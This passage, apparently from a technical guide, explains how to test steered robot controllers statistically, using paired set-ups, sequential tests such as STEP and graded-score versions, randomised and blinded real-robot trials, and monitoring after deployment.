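A robot may have lost some of its old performance even if a test finds no significant difference. If the acceptable loss is 2 points, the steered controller passes with 1,000 episodes, because the 95 per cent range for the drop is about 0.1 to 1.9 points. With 100 episodes, the range runs from a gain of 1.8 points to a loss of 3.8, so the difference isn't significant, but the same controller hasn't yet passed because the loss could be more than 2 points.

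### Why shared starting positions help

Some starting positions are much harder than others. Ankile and colleagues describe a controller that succeeded in 86 per cent of attempts overall, but 95 per cent of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. It therefore failed in about 53 per cent of attempts from that quarter and about 1 per cent of the rest. If two controllers start from different positions, one can look worse because it started from more of the hard ones.

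When both controllers start from the same positions, the engineer can compare their episodes in pairs. Only pairs with different outcomes help show which controller is better. In the formation test, the base controller had collisions in 5 episodes and the steered one in 15. If the steered controller collided in the same 5 set-ups and 10 others, the base controller did better in all 10 differing pairs. Equally good controllers would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 500 tests. If the two never collided in the same set-up, the split is 15 to 5, and equally good controllers would produce one at least that uneven about once in 24 tests.

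Das and colleagues tested every method on the same 1,000 set-ups but do not report how often different methods led to collisions in the same set-ups, so the strength of the paired evidence is unknown. Publishing each method's result for each set-up would let readers work it out.

Pairing does not correct a biased choice of set-ups. In a paired analysis from the 2025 collision study, steering prevented an average of 1.94 collisions per set-up, with a 95 per cent range of 1.86 to 2.01, but this result applies only to set-ups in which the base controller crashed.

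### Trials on the real robot

Trials on a real robot are slow, and Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, report that 10 to 60 per setting is usual. An ordinary statistical test is valid only if you check the result once, so you can't run 20 trials and then add more if the result is unclear. Checking at five evenly spaced points raises the chance of a false discovery from 5 to about 14 per cent.

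The STEP method lets an engineer check the results after every pair of trials, as long as the engineer fixes the error rate and the maximum number of trials beforehand. It needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials than other methods of this kind.

STEP handles only success or failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a task completed. The engineer starts with an evidence value of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies it by

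$$1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})$$

where $r_{\text{new}}$ and $r_{\text{old}}$ are the two scores and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1, chosen before the pair is run. If the new controller is no better than the old one, the multiplier averages at most 1, so the evidence has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. The engineer can stop and declare the new controller better as soon as it does. With $\xi = 0.5$ and scores of 0.8 and 0.4 in every pair, the evidence grows by a fifth each time and passes 20 after 17 pairs. Graded scores often separated two controllers sooner than success rates did, and they suit objectives such as formation error or energy use.

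The engineer should switch between the two controllers in random order so that wear and battery charge affect both equally. The person scoring the trials should not know which controller is running. Ankile and colleagues took this precaution in their 2,550 test episodes.

Even a perfect record on the real robot is weak evidence of safety. A controller that fails in 14 per cent of trials has about a one in twenty chance of completing 20 trials without a failure. Yi and colleagues ran five real trials per task, and four successes in five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 28 to 99 per cent. Real trials are more useful for checking whether continuous measurements, such as energy use and delay, match the simulation.

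### After deployment

The engineer should keep recording the measures from the test, separately for each site or type of ground, along with several others:

- how often the module or filter acts, and how often its corrections reach their permitted maximum
- how often a command arrives late
- how far the robot's observations lie from those in the test
- how the base controller performs in occasional runs with the module switched off, where this is safe

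Testing the robot with and without the module helps locate a fault. If performance falls in both cases, the cause is probably the robot or its surroundings. If it falls only with the module on, the module is more likely the cause.

Retraining is the better route when no steering strength meets the target within the acceptable loss. Corrections that stay at their maximum, or a filter that intervenes constantly, suggest that the base controller's behavior conflicts with the new objective. Repeated failures from the same starting positions at every strength suggest that the controller lacks a necessary movement. Even when a steering module works well, retraining may be worthwhile if the module is never switched off or if several modules have begun to interfere with each other.

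The steered controller can stay in service, provided it still meets the agreed limits, until the retrained one passes the same test.
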